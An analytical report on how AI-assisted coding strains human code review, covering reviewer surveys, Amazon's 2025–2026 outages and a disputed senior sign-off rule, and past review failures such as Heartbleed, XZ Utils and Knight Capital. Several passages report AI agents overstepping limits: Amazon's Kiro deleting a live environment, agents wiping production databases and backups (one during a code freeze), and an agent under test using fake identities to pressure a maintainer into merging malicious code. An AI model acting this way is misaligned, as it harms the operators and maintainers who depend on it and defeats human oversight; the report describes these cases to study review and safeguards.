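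GitHub stores the name of everyone who approves a change, so the records needed for a better measure already exist. A useful count would treat each part of the codebase separately, because a company can have many reviewers overall but only one for payments. In the hypothetical shop, Priya gives 15 of the team's 36 weekly approvals, or 42%. For payments alone, she gives nine of twelve, or 75%, and Tom gives the other three. Even this count would overstate the number of qualified payments reviewers, because it would include Tom, who no longer knows the code.

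## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can fill some of the gaps in company records, because reviewers know whether they studied a change before approving it or were too tired to open it. But reviewers can't report defects that nobody noticed, and their answers depend on how accurately they remember what review felt like before AI tools.

### Who answered

The most detailed answers come from Newman and colleagues. They don't name the company they studied, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, which makes the paper's unflattering results somewhat more believable.

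The researchers randomly sampled 50,000 people who had commented in any of the company's repositories in the previous six weeks. They emailed the survey to 28,130 of them in July and August 2026 and used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only finished surveys. Overloaded reviewers may have ignored the email or been especially keen to complain, and the response rate doesn't show which. The sample also excluded anyone who had approved changes without commenting during those six weeks, and their answers might have been quite different.

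Most of the percentages come from far fewer than 2,590 people, because the researchers split the questionnaire into two branches and showed many questions to only a random subset. About 300 people typically answered each question about what had changed since AI-assisted authoring began, so sampling error alone could move any of those percentages by about six points in either direction.

### More to review, and less thorough review

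Fifty-six percent of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, while 22% said it had become easier. The table shows some of the other answers. Its two right-hand columns leave out people who saw no change.

| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
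| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The same mistakes appeared across changes | 23% | 24% | 32% |
| A change they wanted to review merged without them | 15% | 19% | 14% |
| The author's revisions didn't address their comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |
| The author didn't seem to respect their time | 13% | 22% | 31% |

The survey answers on thoroughness are consistent with the records of the company that set out to double its output, where the share of pull requests with a substantive review roughly halved. Those records couldn't show whether reviewers had stopped commenting because the code had improved. The survey makes better code less likely to be the only reason, since many reviewers say they are reading less closely than they think they should. However, the survey was done at a different company, so the two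 sets of evidence don't describe the same approvals.

The survey found no significant rise in changes that merged without a review the respondent had wanted to give, while the same records show that people at the other company reviewed a shrinking share of pull requests. Both can be true, because a reviewer can report a missed review only if she wanted to do it and later learned that the change had merged. Interviewees said they usually recognise such cases in hindsight. The survey answers would not include changes that nobody wanted to review.

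Fifty-six percent of respondents also said that review left them more mentally drained than before (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee, whose employer wanted developers to stay fully in control of the code, said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." Overloaded reviewers who are given more hours for review may catch the fewest problems in those extra hours.

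A second survey found a similar rise in volume in a very different population. Rahman and colleagues received usable answers from 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited mainly through open-source projects and LinkedIn. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Since such requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers published their results in two papers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The two papers have exactly matching samples, so they should count as one survey.

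### AI review and the reviewer's load

Newman and colleagues checked whether reviewers who used AI review found it easier to keep up. They asked respondents whether they had used AI to review, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on changes they reviewed, and how often they did each. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty, either now or compared with before AI-assisted authoring. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

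If overloaded people are the most likely to adopt AI review tools, users will look worse off than non-users even if the tools help them. One interviewee built his own review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said AI had made them faster and 11% said it had made them slower.

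Even when AI speeds up each review, reviewers can end up with more work if there are more reviews to do. If AI cuts the time per review by 20% while the number of reviews grows by half, total review time still rises by 20%. Reviewers may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from ChatGPT's comments finished no sooner than those who started from scratch, although the experiment used an older model.

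Respondents were less confident about the issues the tools missed. Fifty-four percent said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Reviewers who believe AI has improved their work overall can still have this worry, because a tool that finds many small problems makes it tempting to stop looking.

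AI comments can also confuse authors about who has checked their work. One interviewee said colleagues who see an AI review assume that no human has looked at the change. Another didn't run AI reviews on other people's changes because that would mean verifying everything the tool produced. For a final reviewer, this checking adds to the work of reading the code.

### The busiest reviewers describe a worse problem

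Survey respondents and interviewees gave different accounts of how authors behave. As the table shows, survey respondents more often said that ignored comments, repeated mistakes and disrespect for their time had become less common. The 24 interviewees, most of whom the researchers had picked for their heavy review loads, described the opposite. One concluded that reviewers now carried more responsibility and authors carried none, after trying to coach an author's AI tool through a change that it never got right.

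Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers may simply meet these problems more often. They also recruited most interviewees from two repositories, one of which contains a lot of legacy code, where AI tools tend to be imprecise. If that is the reason, a company-wide survey is a poor way to learn how the company's most important reviewers are coping. Most respondents could say that authors have become more considerate while the only payments expert is repeatedly blocking the same faulty change.

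The explanation is still a guess, because twenty-four people are too few to establish a trend and the survey questions may not have captured what respondents meant. A company could check the explanation by sorting its own survey answers by how many changes each respondent approves.

### When an author's record stops being a guide

Reviewers save time by reading some authors' changes less closely than others'. Suppose Priya, the hypothetical shop's payments expert, has thirty reviews a week, twenty from colleagues she trusts and ten from people who are new to the code. If she spends five minutes on each trusted colleague's change and twenty on each newcomer's, she needs five hours. If agents write all thirty changes and she can no longer tell which authors checked the result, spending twenty minutes on each takes ten hours. If she has only five hours, each change gets ten minutes, which is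 half of what newcomers' changes got before.

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 respondents matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For human-authored changes, 78% let the author's track record influence their initial trust, and 73% considered the author's familiarity with that part of the system. For AI-authored changes, 58% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the tool, but only 44% considered that person's familiarity with the system. Many reviewers therefore still consider a person's history, but it is weaker evidence about AI-authored code, because a prompter with an excellent record may not have read the code.

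Respondents made up for the lost information by relying more on their own reasoning. For AI-authored changes, 55% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases as what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve, compared with 29% for human-authored changes. Tests that cover the risky behaviour were chosen by 24% for AI-authored changes and 41% for human-authored ones. When checking difficult logic, 71% would ask a human author for clarification, while 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI tool.

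The approval then depends more on one person's reasoning. If part of an AI-authored change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44% of respondents said they would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for human-authored changes. Only 17% would ask another reviewer, compared with 11% for human-authored changes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Blocking keeps a doubtful change out, but it makes everyone wait for the same reviewer, who may already be the bottleneck.

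Reviewers can partly substitute an author's behaviour during the current review for the author's past record. When newcomers submit AI-authored work, 82% of respondents give a lot of weight to a professional response to initial feedback, while only 23% give as much to an active GitHub profile. This is sensible, since an author who hasn't understood the change will struggle to answer questions about it. But a reviewer sees the response only after reading the change and writing feedback, so she can't use it to decide which changes deserve less of her time.

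The two surveys differ on where reviewers' remaining effort goes. At Newman and colleagues' company, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. Rahman and colleagues asked people to rank eight review activities by the time they take. Design ranked lower for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones, while running the code and checking tests ranked higher. The results may differ because automated reviewers at the large company clear away more of the small problems first. The questions also differ, since one compares current reviews with past ones and the other compares AI-authored changes with human-authored ones.

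### Who will review next

Code review has long helped junior engineers become senior ones. A junior writes a refund calculation, Priya explains why it fails when a customer has already used part of a gift card, and the junior gets it right the next time. After a few years of this, he can review refund code himself. If an agent writes the calculation and the junior pastes Priya's comment into the agent's prompt, the agent fixes the code, but the junior may learn nothing about refunds.

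In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of reviewers agreed that their interactions with code authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. One interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs." In the other survey, 195 people gave substantive answers about how their communication differs for AI-authored changes, and 28% of them described a move from mentoring towards blunter, more transactional comments.

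*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of AI's effects on review from practitioners' blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. In this theory, a loss of reviewing skill could reinforce itself. A heavier load makes reviews shallower, so reviewers and authors learn less from them. People who write less code themselves also become worse at judging it. One practitioner quoted in the paper asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" As fewer people can review well, more of the load falls on those who still can.

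Agarwal and colleagues present this as a proposal for others to test. They used a language model for the first round of coding on their texts. Some of those texts may be machine-written or come from companies with a product to sell. They then worked out the 26 factors and 67 relationships by hand, and acknowledge that another team might have drawn them differently. The texts are good evidence that the worry about skills is widespread, but they don't measure anyone's skill. They also include the opposite view, that reading AI-written changes trains people to spot subtle bugs.

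Newman and colleagues' survey offers some support for that more hopeful view. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, while 38% disagreed. Reviewing therefore still keeps many of them informed, though that does little to help a junior whom nobody asks to review.

Juniors are best placed to say whether they are learning less, but the survey included few of them. Only 209 respondents, or 8%, had done all their reviewing since AI-assisted authoring began. Some of them may learn from AI tools what they would once have learned from a senior colleague. If they don't, a company may not notice for years, because its existing experts will keep approving changes until they leave.

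### Stated caution and actual approvals

Most of the 239 respondents said they were stricter with AI-authored changes, and 61% said these changes required more evidence. Even when all automated checks had passed, only 20% were likely to accept an AI-authored refactoring (a change meant to tidy code without altering what it does) without further explanation, compared with 52% for a human-authored one.

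Repository records mostly contradict these answers. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues examined, AI-assisted pull requests got human review less often than other pull requests. Reviewers who block doubtful changes in principle may approve them when busy, and people with strict standards may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire about review. Rahman and colleagues also always asked about human-authored changes first, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast them with AI-assisted ones. The answers probably reflect what reviewers think they should do more than what they do.

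The records aren't all consistent, though. Agarwal and colleagues traced the histories of public GitHub projects and found that more than half of merged pull requests from agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the share for human-written ones, which held steady at 14%. They warn that counting the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer, instead of as the author, can reverse the result of comparing how much independent review agents' and people's work gets.

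They contrast this trend with *Habituation at the Gate*, which reported that repeat reviewers scrutinized changes less over time. Both findings can be true, because one is about how many changes get a reviewer and the other is about how each reviewer behaves. A project could end up with human approval on nearly every agent-written change while its reviewers read each one a little less carefully than the last.

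### A vendor's survey of production failures

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live services, surveyed technology leaders in 2026 about what happens after approval. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. A large majority of organisations had at least one production failure tied to such code in the previous six months, and about three in ten had found new security vulnerabilities.

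The article doesn't give the number of respondents or how New Relic chose them, and the survey's main lesson, that companies need to monitor AI-generated code closely in production, supports the case for buying New Relic's products. The failure figure also means little on its own because, according to the same article, AI writes most of the new code at most US technology companies. If so, most failures at those companies will involve AI-written code even if it is no worse than the code people write.

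In New Relic's comparison, AI-generated code reportedly causes nearly twice as many critical problems at runtime as peer-reviewed human-written code. If much of the AI-generated code was deployed without a close reading, the comparison mixes the effect of who wrote the code with that of whether anyone reviewed it. The gap could come largely from skipped reviews, in which case unreviewed human-written code might do just as badly.

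One finding, if it holds up, bears on the dependence on a few experts. Engineers who keep live services running reported losing up to a third of their week to sorting out and reworking AI-generated code that had reached production unchecked. That figure is the maximum, not the average. But Help Net Security describes these engineers as the most experienced people on their teams, and where they also approve changes, repairs leave them less time for review.

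## Amazon's outages and the disputed senior sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was requiring senior engineers' approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denied having such a rule. The evidence consists of two statements by Amazon, internal documents that reporters saw, and extensive commentary on both. This evidence is detailed enough to check the reported rule against the outages that supposedly prompted it.

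### Kiro and the cost tool

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's Cost Explorer failed in mainland China. The tool shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, what they are spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

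In a February 2026 reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program works under), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company called the interruption brief and said that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. In the reply, Amazon didn't dispute the 13-hour figure or deny that Kiro made the change.

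The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related incident at AWS. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is about which part of the company had the incident.

The two explanations of the December failure are compatible. The permissions allowed the agent to delete the environment, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it, so permissions that are tolerable for people may be too broad for an agent.

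Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". It didn't say what the reviewer checks. If a colleague approves access before the work starts, she can judge whether the engineer needs it, but she won't see an agent's later decision to delete something. To catch that, she would have to approve the command itself. Quinn (2026) objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that peer review requires the people Amazon had been laying off.

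### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Details of two of them come from NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report, which drew on internal Amazon documents. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, reportedly helped trigger the problem. On March 5, Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Customers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon publicly blamed a faulty "software code deployment", and its later statement gives no figures for lost orders.

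Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, devoted the retail technology group's weekly meeting on March 10 to the outages and asked staff to attend, though attendance is normally optional. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, his briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The note didn't identify the incidents.

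Roytburg adds that an early version of the document traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times reportedly saw both versions. Managers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or to remove a claim they couldn't support.

### One sentence about senior engineers

The evidence for the sign-off rule is one sentence in which the Financial Times paraphrased Treadwell's note. In one copy of the article, junior and mid-level engineers "require" approval from "more senior engineers" for any AI-assisted change. In the version that Ars Technica republished, which SoylentNews (2026) reproduces, they "will now require" it. Only the second wording makes clear that the requirement was new. "More senior" is also ambiguous, since it might allow a mid-level engineer to approve a junior engineer's change.

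Other outlets lost these ambiguities. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* stated as fact that a senior engineer had to approve every such change. TechRadar's headline, *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, reversed the rule by saying that senior engineers needed approval too. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, treated the senior reviews as Amazon's actual response and advised other companies to adopt them for critical systems. All this coverage appears to be based on the same report, so it adds no independent confirmation.

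The day after the meeting, Amazon said in a second statement that the meeting had reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week. It said only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company had since updated its guidance. Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims. The company told Rogelberg for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

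Amazon's account of the outages conflicts with the briefing note less than the headlines suggest. When an engineer makes a change on an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted even if AI wrote none of the code, so both accounts can be accurate. The note also described a trend over several months, while Amazon counted incidents from one week.

Accounts of the sign-off rule conflict. Amazon's denial is specific and on the record, although the company sells AI coding tools and has an interest in protecting their reputation. The news report of the rule relies on a paraphrase of a document that the public hasn't seen. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or he may have described a practice in part of the retail business that reporters took for a company-wide policy. Either would explain the contradiction, but no public evidence supports either one. The rule is therefore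 best treated as a reported proposal that Amazon denies adopting.

### The 90-day reset and later news

There is more evidence for a 90-day "code safety reset." NDTV, again relaying Business Insider, reported that it covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers working on them had to get two people to review each change, use an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called these temporary practices "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

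Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported both the reset and Amazon's denial that senior engineers must approve every AI-assisted change. The two are compatible because the reset reportedly applied to all changes to important systems, whether or not anyone had used AI. Amazon's March statement doesn't mention the reset. If the 90 days began with the meeting, they ended in early June. Amazon has not published the results.

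Later that month, a local news site reported doubts within Amazon about human approval in general. It quoted the company's top security engineer as saying that "Humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*). One engineer's view in a minor outlet is weak evidence of company policy, but it fits the promise of automated safeguards.

In October, Amazon published a memo urging its engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. Terkowitz (2026) introduces it in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews deeply flawed and warns against making them targets, though it says they still correlate well with useful results. A target for completed reviews would be particularly harmful for a senior approver, who could meet it most easily by skimming.

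Meanwhile, AWS was giving agents more of the work. In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a tool that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. A fault in such a tool would usually do much less damage than one in Amazon's checkout. At the company's December conference, an AWS speaker said that teams that had changed their working habits slowed down at first but were now releasing code a median of about four times as often. He gave no further details of the study, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*. More frequent releases would also mean more approvals if a senior engineer still had to sign off on each release.

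### Which failures the rule would have caught

The reported rule would probably not have prevented the December failure, even if it had applied at AWS. Kiro seems to have acted directly on a running system, using permissions it already had. A rule about approving code changes takes effect only when someone submits a change for approval. Narrower permissions or a technical block on deleting live environments would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to notice a mistake.

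The March incident involving AI most strongly supports the rule. It was probably the March 2 outage, since Amazon says only one incident involved AI and internal documents reportedly link that outage to Q. An experienced engineer might have known that the wiki behind the AI tool's suggestion was out of date. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Resolve AI founder Spiros Xanthos said that very experienced developers know how a live system behaves, while models mostly have access only to its code. But a senior engineer who had learned the same outdated procedure might have approved the change.

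The reported rule might not have sent the change to a senior reviewer. If an agent writes code, the company can use its records to identify the change as AI-assisted. If an engineer asks an AI a question, reads the answer and types the change himself, the company may have to rely on him to mention it, and he may honestly think the work is his own. Amazon described the cause of this incident as "unrelated to AI", so an engineer using the company's own classification could reasonably have left the change unmarked. Amazon also has not disclosed the engineer's grade, and the rule would not have covered him if he was already senior.

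By the reported figures, the March 5 outage accounted for 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents. The rule would not have prevented it if, as Amazon's account implies, the outage didn't involve AI. Even if it did, someone had reportedly bypassed an existing approval process, and requiring another signature doesn't help if engineers can deploy without the first. The remedy is a deployment system that blocks unapproved changes.

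The 90-day reset fits these failures better. It requires engineers to use the approval tool, which addresses the reported cause of the March 5 outage if they can't bypass the tool. It also requires a second reviewer whatever the author's grade, and that reviewer might have questioned the bad advice behind the other incident. The reset's trigger is also more reliable, because a company can check whether a change affects one of 335 listed systems much more easily than whether an engineer consulted an AI tool. The reset still wouldn't stop an agent with excessive permissions from acting outside the deployment process.

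### The load on senior engineers

In a hypothetical department of 50 engineers, ten are senior, and everyone makes three changes a week. If anyone can review a colleague's work and reviews are shared equally, each person reviews three changes a week. If three-quarters of the 120 weekly changes by the 40 less senior engineers are AI-assisted and need a senior signature, each senior engineer must review nine a week, on top of any that don't fall under the rule. If the company lays off two of the ten, the figure rises to about eleven, and if agents then double everyone's output, it passes 22.

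A rule based on the importance of the system could require much less review work. If 15 of the department's 150 weekly changes affect critical systems, a second review of each adds 15 reviews a week, and any qualified engineer could do them. A rule based on AI use covers more changes as adoption grows, until it applies to nearly everything less senior staff write. It also gives junior engineers in a hurry a reason not to mention that they used AI.

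Nobody outside Amazon can do this calculation with real numbers. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, but these totals don't show how many senior engineers left. Roytburg says most of the October cuts fell on middle managers. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more "Sev2" incidents each day, which need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. If the engineers are right and senior staff handle many of these incidents, a sign-off rule would have competed for the same people's time.

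### No before-and-after figures

Amazon has published no data showing whether senior sign-off or the 90-day reset made its website safer. A drop in outages after March would be hard to interpret, because a company that introduces new rules after an unusually bad week will probably see fewer outages in the following weeks whatever it does. The reset also deliberately slowed changes, and fewer changes should cause fewer failures even if reviewers catch nothing. A useful comparison would count incidents per change, before and after March, on the 335 systems and on similar systems outside the programme.

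The outages don't show how risky Amazon's AI-assisted changes are. One AI-related incident out of four would be a low share if engineers used AI for most of their changes, but a high one if they used it for a tenth. Amazon hasn't said what proportion of changes involved AI, and four incidents would be too few to measure the risk even if it had.

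## Other incidents in which review failed, held or was missing

Amazon has said little about who approved the changes behind its outages. Other organisations have published fuller accounts of their own failures, and regulators and open-source projects have documented older ones in detail. Several of these cases involve no AI, but they show how human review can fail whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

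### A bug that several reviews missed at Anthropic

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and was performing worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three separate changes.

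Only one of the three was a coding error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming a session cheaper and faster by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude continued with less and less of the reasoning behind its work.

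The change had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle and arose where three parts of the product meet. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for engineers to reproduce. Users' reports led Anthropic to the bug, which it fixed on 10 April, 15 days after release.

Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests with access to the other repositories it needed for complete context. The reviewer found the bug with the newer Opus 4.7 but missed it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer more repositories to read, which suggests that some of the necessary information was outside the pull request. If so, another engineer reading the same pull request would probably have missed the bug too. The test is limited because Anthropic chose pull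 requests it already knew were faulty and didn't report how often the newer model raises false alarms.

Anthropic hasn't said whether a person or a model wrote the change, though Claude may well have, since it writes most of the company's code. It also hasn't said how many people reviewed the change, how senior they were or how many other requests they had waiting. But the change went through several reviews, so no single reviewer was the only check.

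Code review had little chance of stopping the other two changes, because a reviewer could see what each one did but not how much it would harm the quality of Claude's work. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default to make it faster, and it reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 16 April, after weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, it added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

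A fault in a coding agent can also make reviewers' work harder at other companies. Fortune reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code quality. If they were right, reviewers there received worse code for several weeks without knowing why.

### One reviewer and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014, the public learned of a flaw in it, called Heartbleed, that let outsiders read private data from a server's memory, including encryption keys. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24% to 55% of popular websites that used this type of encryption.

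Robin Seggelmann, a contributor, had introduced the flaw in a new feature called heartbeats. One computer sends another a short message, and the other sends it back to show that the connection still works. Each message includes a number giving its length. The new code did not check that number, so if it was larger than the message's actual length, the reply could include other data from the server's memory.

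Henson (2011), in *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, listed one reviewer, "steve", who appears to have been Stephen Henson, the OpenSSL developer who committed the change. He committed it just before 11 p.m. UTC on New Year's Eve. The log doesn't show when or how carefully he read the change, so we can't conclude that the date affected his review.

The code that Henson accepted checks the length in the part that sends heartbeats, but the length there is fixed at a safe value, so the check can never fail. The part that receives heartbeats, where an untrusted sender supplies the length, has a comment on how much memory the reply needs but doesn't compare the stated length with the message's actual length. To catch the flaw, the reviewer had to notice that a check was missing from code that looked careful.

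In a statement supplied by his employer and reported by The Register (2014), Seggelmann admitted making the mistake by accident. Zeus News quotes him as saying that the reviewer "apparently also didn't notice the missing validation". No later check caught the flaw for more than two years. In the eventual fix, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, Henson credited Neel Mehta of Google's security team with discovering the flaw.

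Heartbleed is a clear example of a single point of failure in review, because one person's approval put the flaw into OpenSSL, which much of the internet relied on. Walden reports that when the flaw came to light in 2014, the project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. These figures don't show how much work the reviewer faced at the end of 2011.

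### Pressure on maintainers

An attacker can also target the person who controls the code. XZ Utils is a data-compression program included in most versions of Linux. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2022, several accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that he had limited capacity, partly for health reasons, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending in useful changes, became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into some of the computers that ran them.

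Many people suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the plot, though nobody has proved it publicly. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower. By then the affected versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux, so few users had installed them.

The attacker, Jia Tan, gained the power to publish releases by being added as a second maintainer, which is the usual remedy for dependence on one person. A rule requiring two approvals would have given some protection, because Collin would have had to agree to each of Jia Tan's changes, but Collin was short of energy and had come to trust Jia Tan. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases, so Collin wouldn't have seen all of it by reviewing changes to the shared codebase.

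In July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in several cases the agents narrowly failed because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

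### Knight Capital's missing second check

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of a faulty software deployment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), no second technician had reviewed the deployment, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a review.

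Knight was replacing old code in the system that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. A technician copied the new code to seven of the system's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old program. When orders with that setting arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old program.

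That program should have stopped buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and hadn't retested the program, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Someone who reviewed only the new code could reasonably have approved it, since it worked on seven servers. An experienced reviewer might have objected to reusing the old setting, but anyone could have caught the technician's mistake by comparing the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. A program could have made the same comparison after every deployment.

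Knight had deployed the new code in stages, starting with a few servers on 27 July. A staged release tests a change only under the conditions that occur during it, and this one gave no warning because the type of order that triggered the fault didn't begin arriving until 1 August.

An internal system sent 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened that morning, according to the SEC's announcement of the charges. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages as they came in. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run the old program too.

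Nothing stopped Knight's trading automatically. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could block orders. A person had to watch a screen, remember the limit and notice that the account had passed it. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million even if an attentive person had taken only five minutes to act.

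### Changes that went around the reviewer

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension without persuading a reviewer to accept it. The extension adds Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token, a kind of password for software, with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public codebase, and the release process automatically included that code in the version sent to customers.

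No check stopped the malicious code from reaching customers. They were safe because a syntax error made the code invalid and prevented it from running. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one.

AWS hasn't said whether changes to the extension required approval. If they did, the token let the attacker skip it, and if not, that one token was enough to publish code to customers. A more careful reviewer would have made no difference in either case. SLSA permits exemptions for trusted bots, which carry a similar risk because anyone who gains control of a bot's credentials also gains its exemption.

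An agent with direct access to a live system can do damage without proposing a code change, as reportedly happened when Amazon's Cost Explorer failed. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes an agent that deleted a start-up's production database and every volume backup in April 2026. The deletion took one instruction and nine seconds. He also mentions an agent that deleted another company's production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

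Woodruff, a commentator, retells each of these cases in a sentence or two, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the SEC's findings or AWS's bulletin. If they are right, a human check could have helped only before the command ran, because nobody can intervene usefully in nine seconds. The code freeze was a rule that the agent could still technically break, much like the approval process that someone at Amazon reportedly bypassed before the 5 March outage.

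### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service failed worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations, courts in several countries had problems, and one consultancy estimated the losses at about $7 billion. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Declares Code Red After Nearly 24-Hour Outage Hit Users Worldwide* (2026) quotes a Microsoft statement calling the failure "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents".

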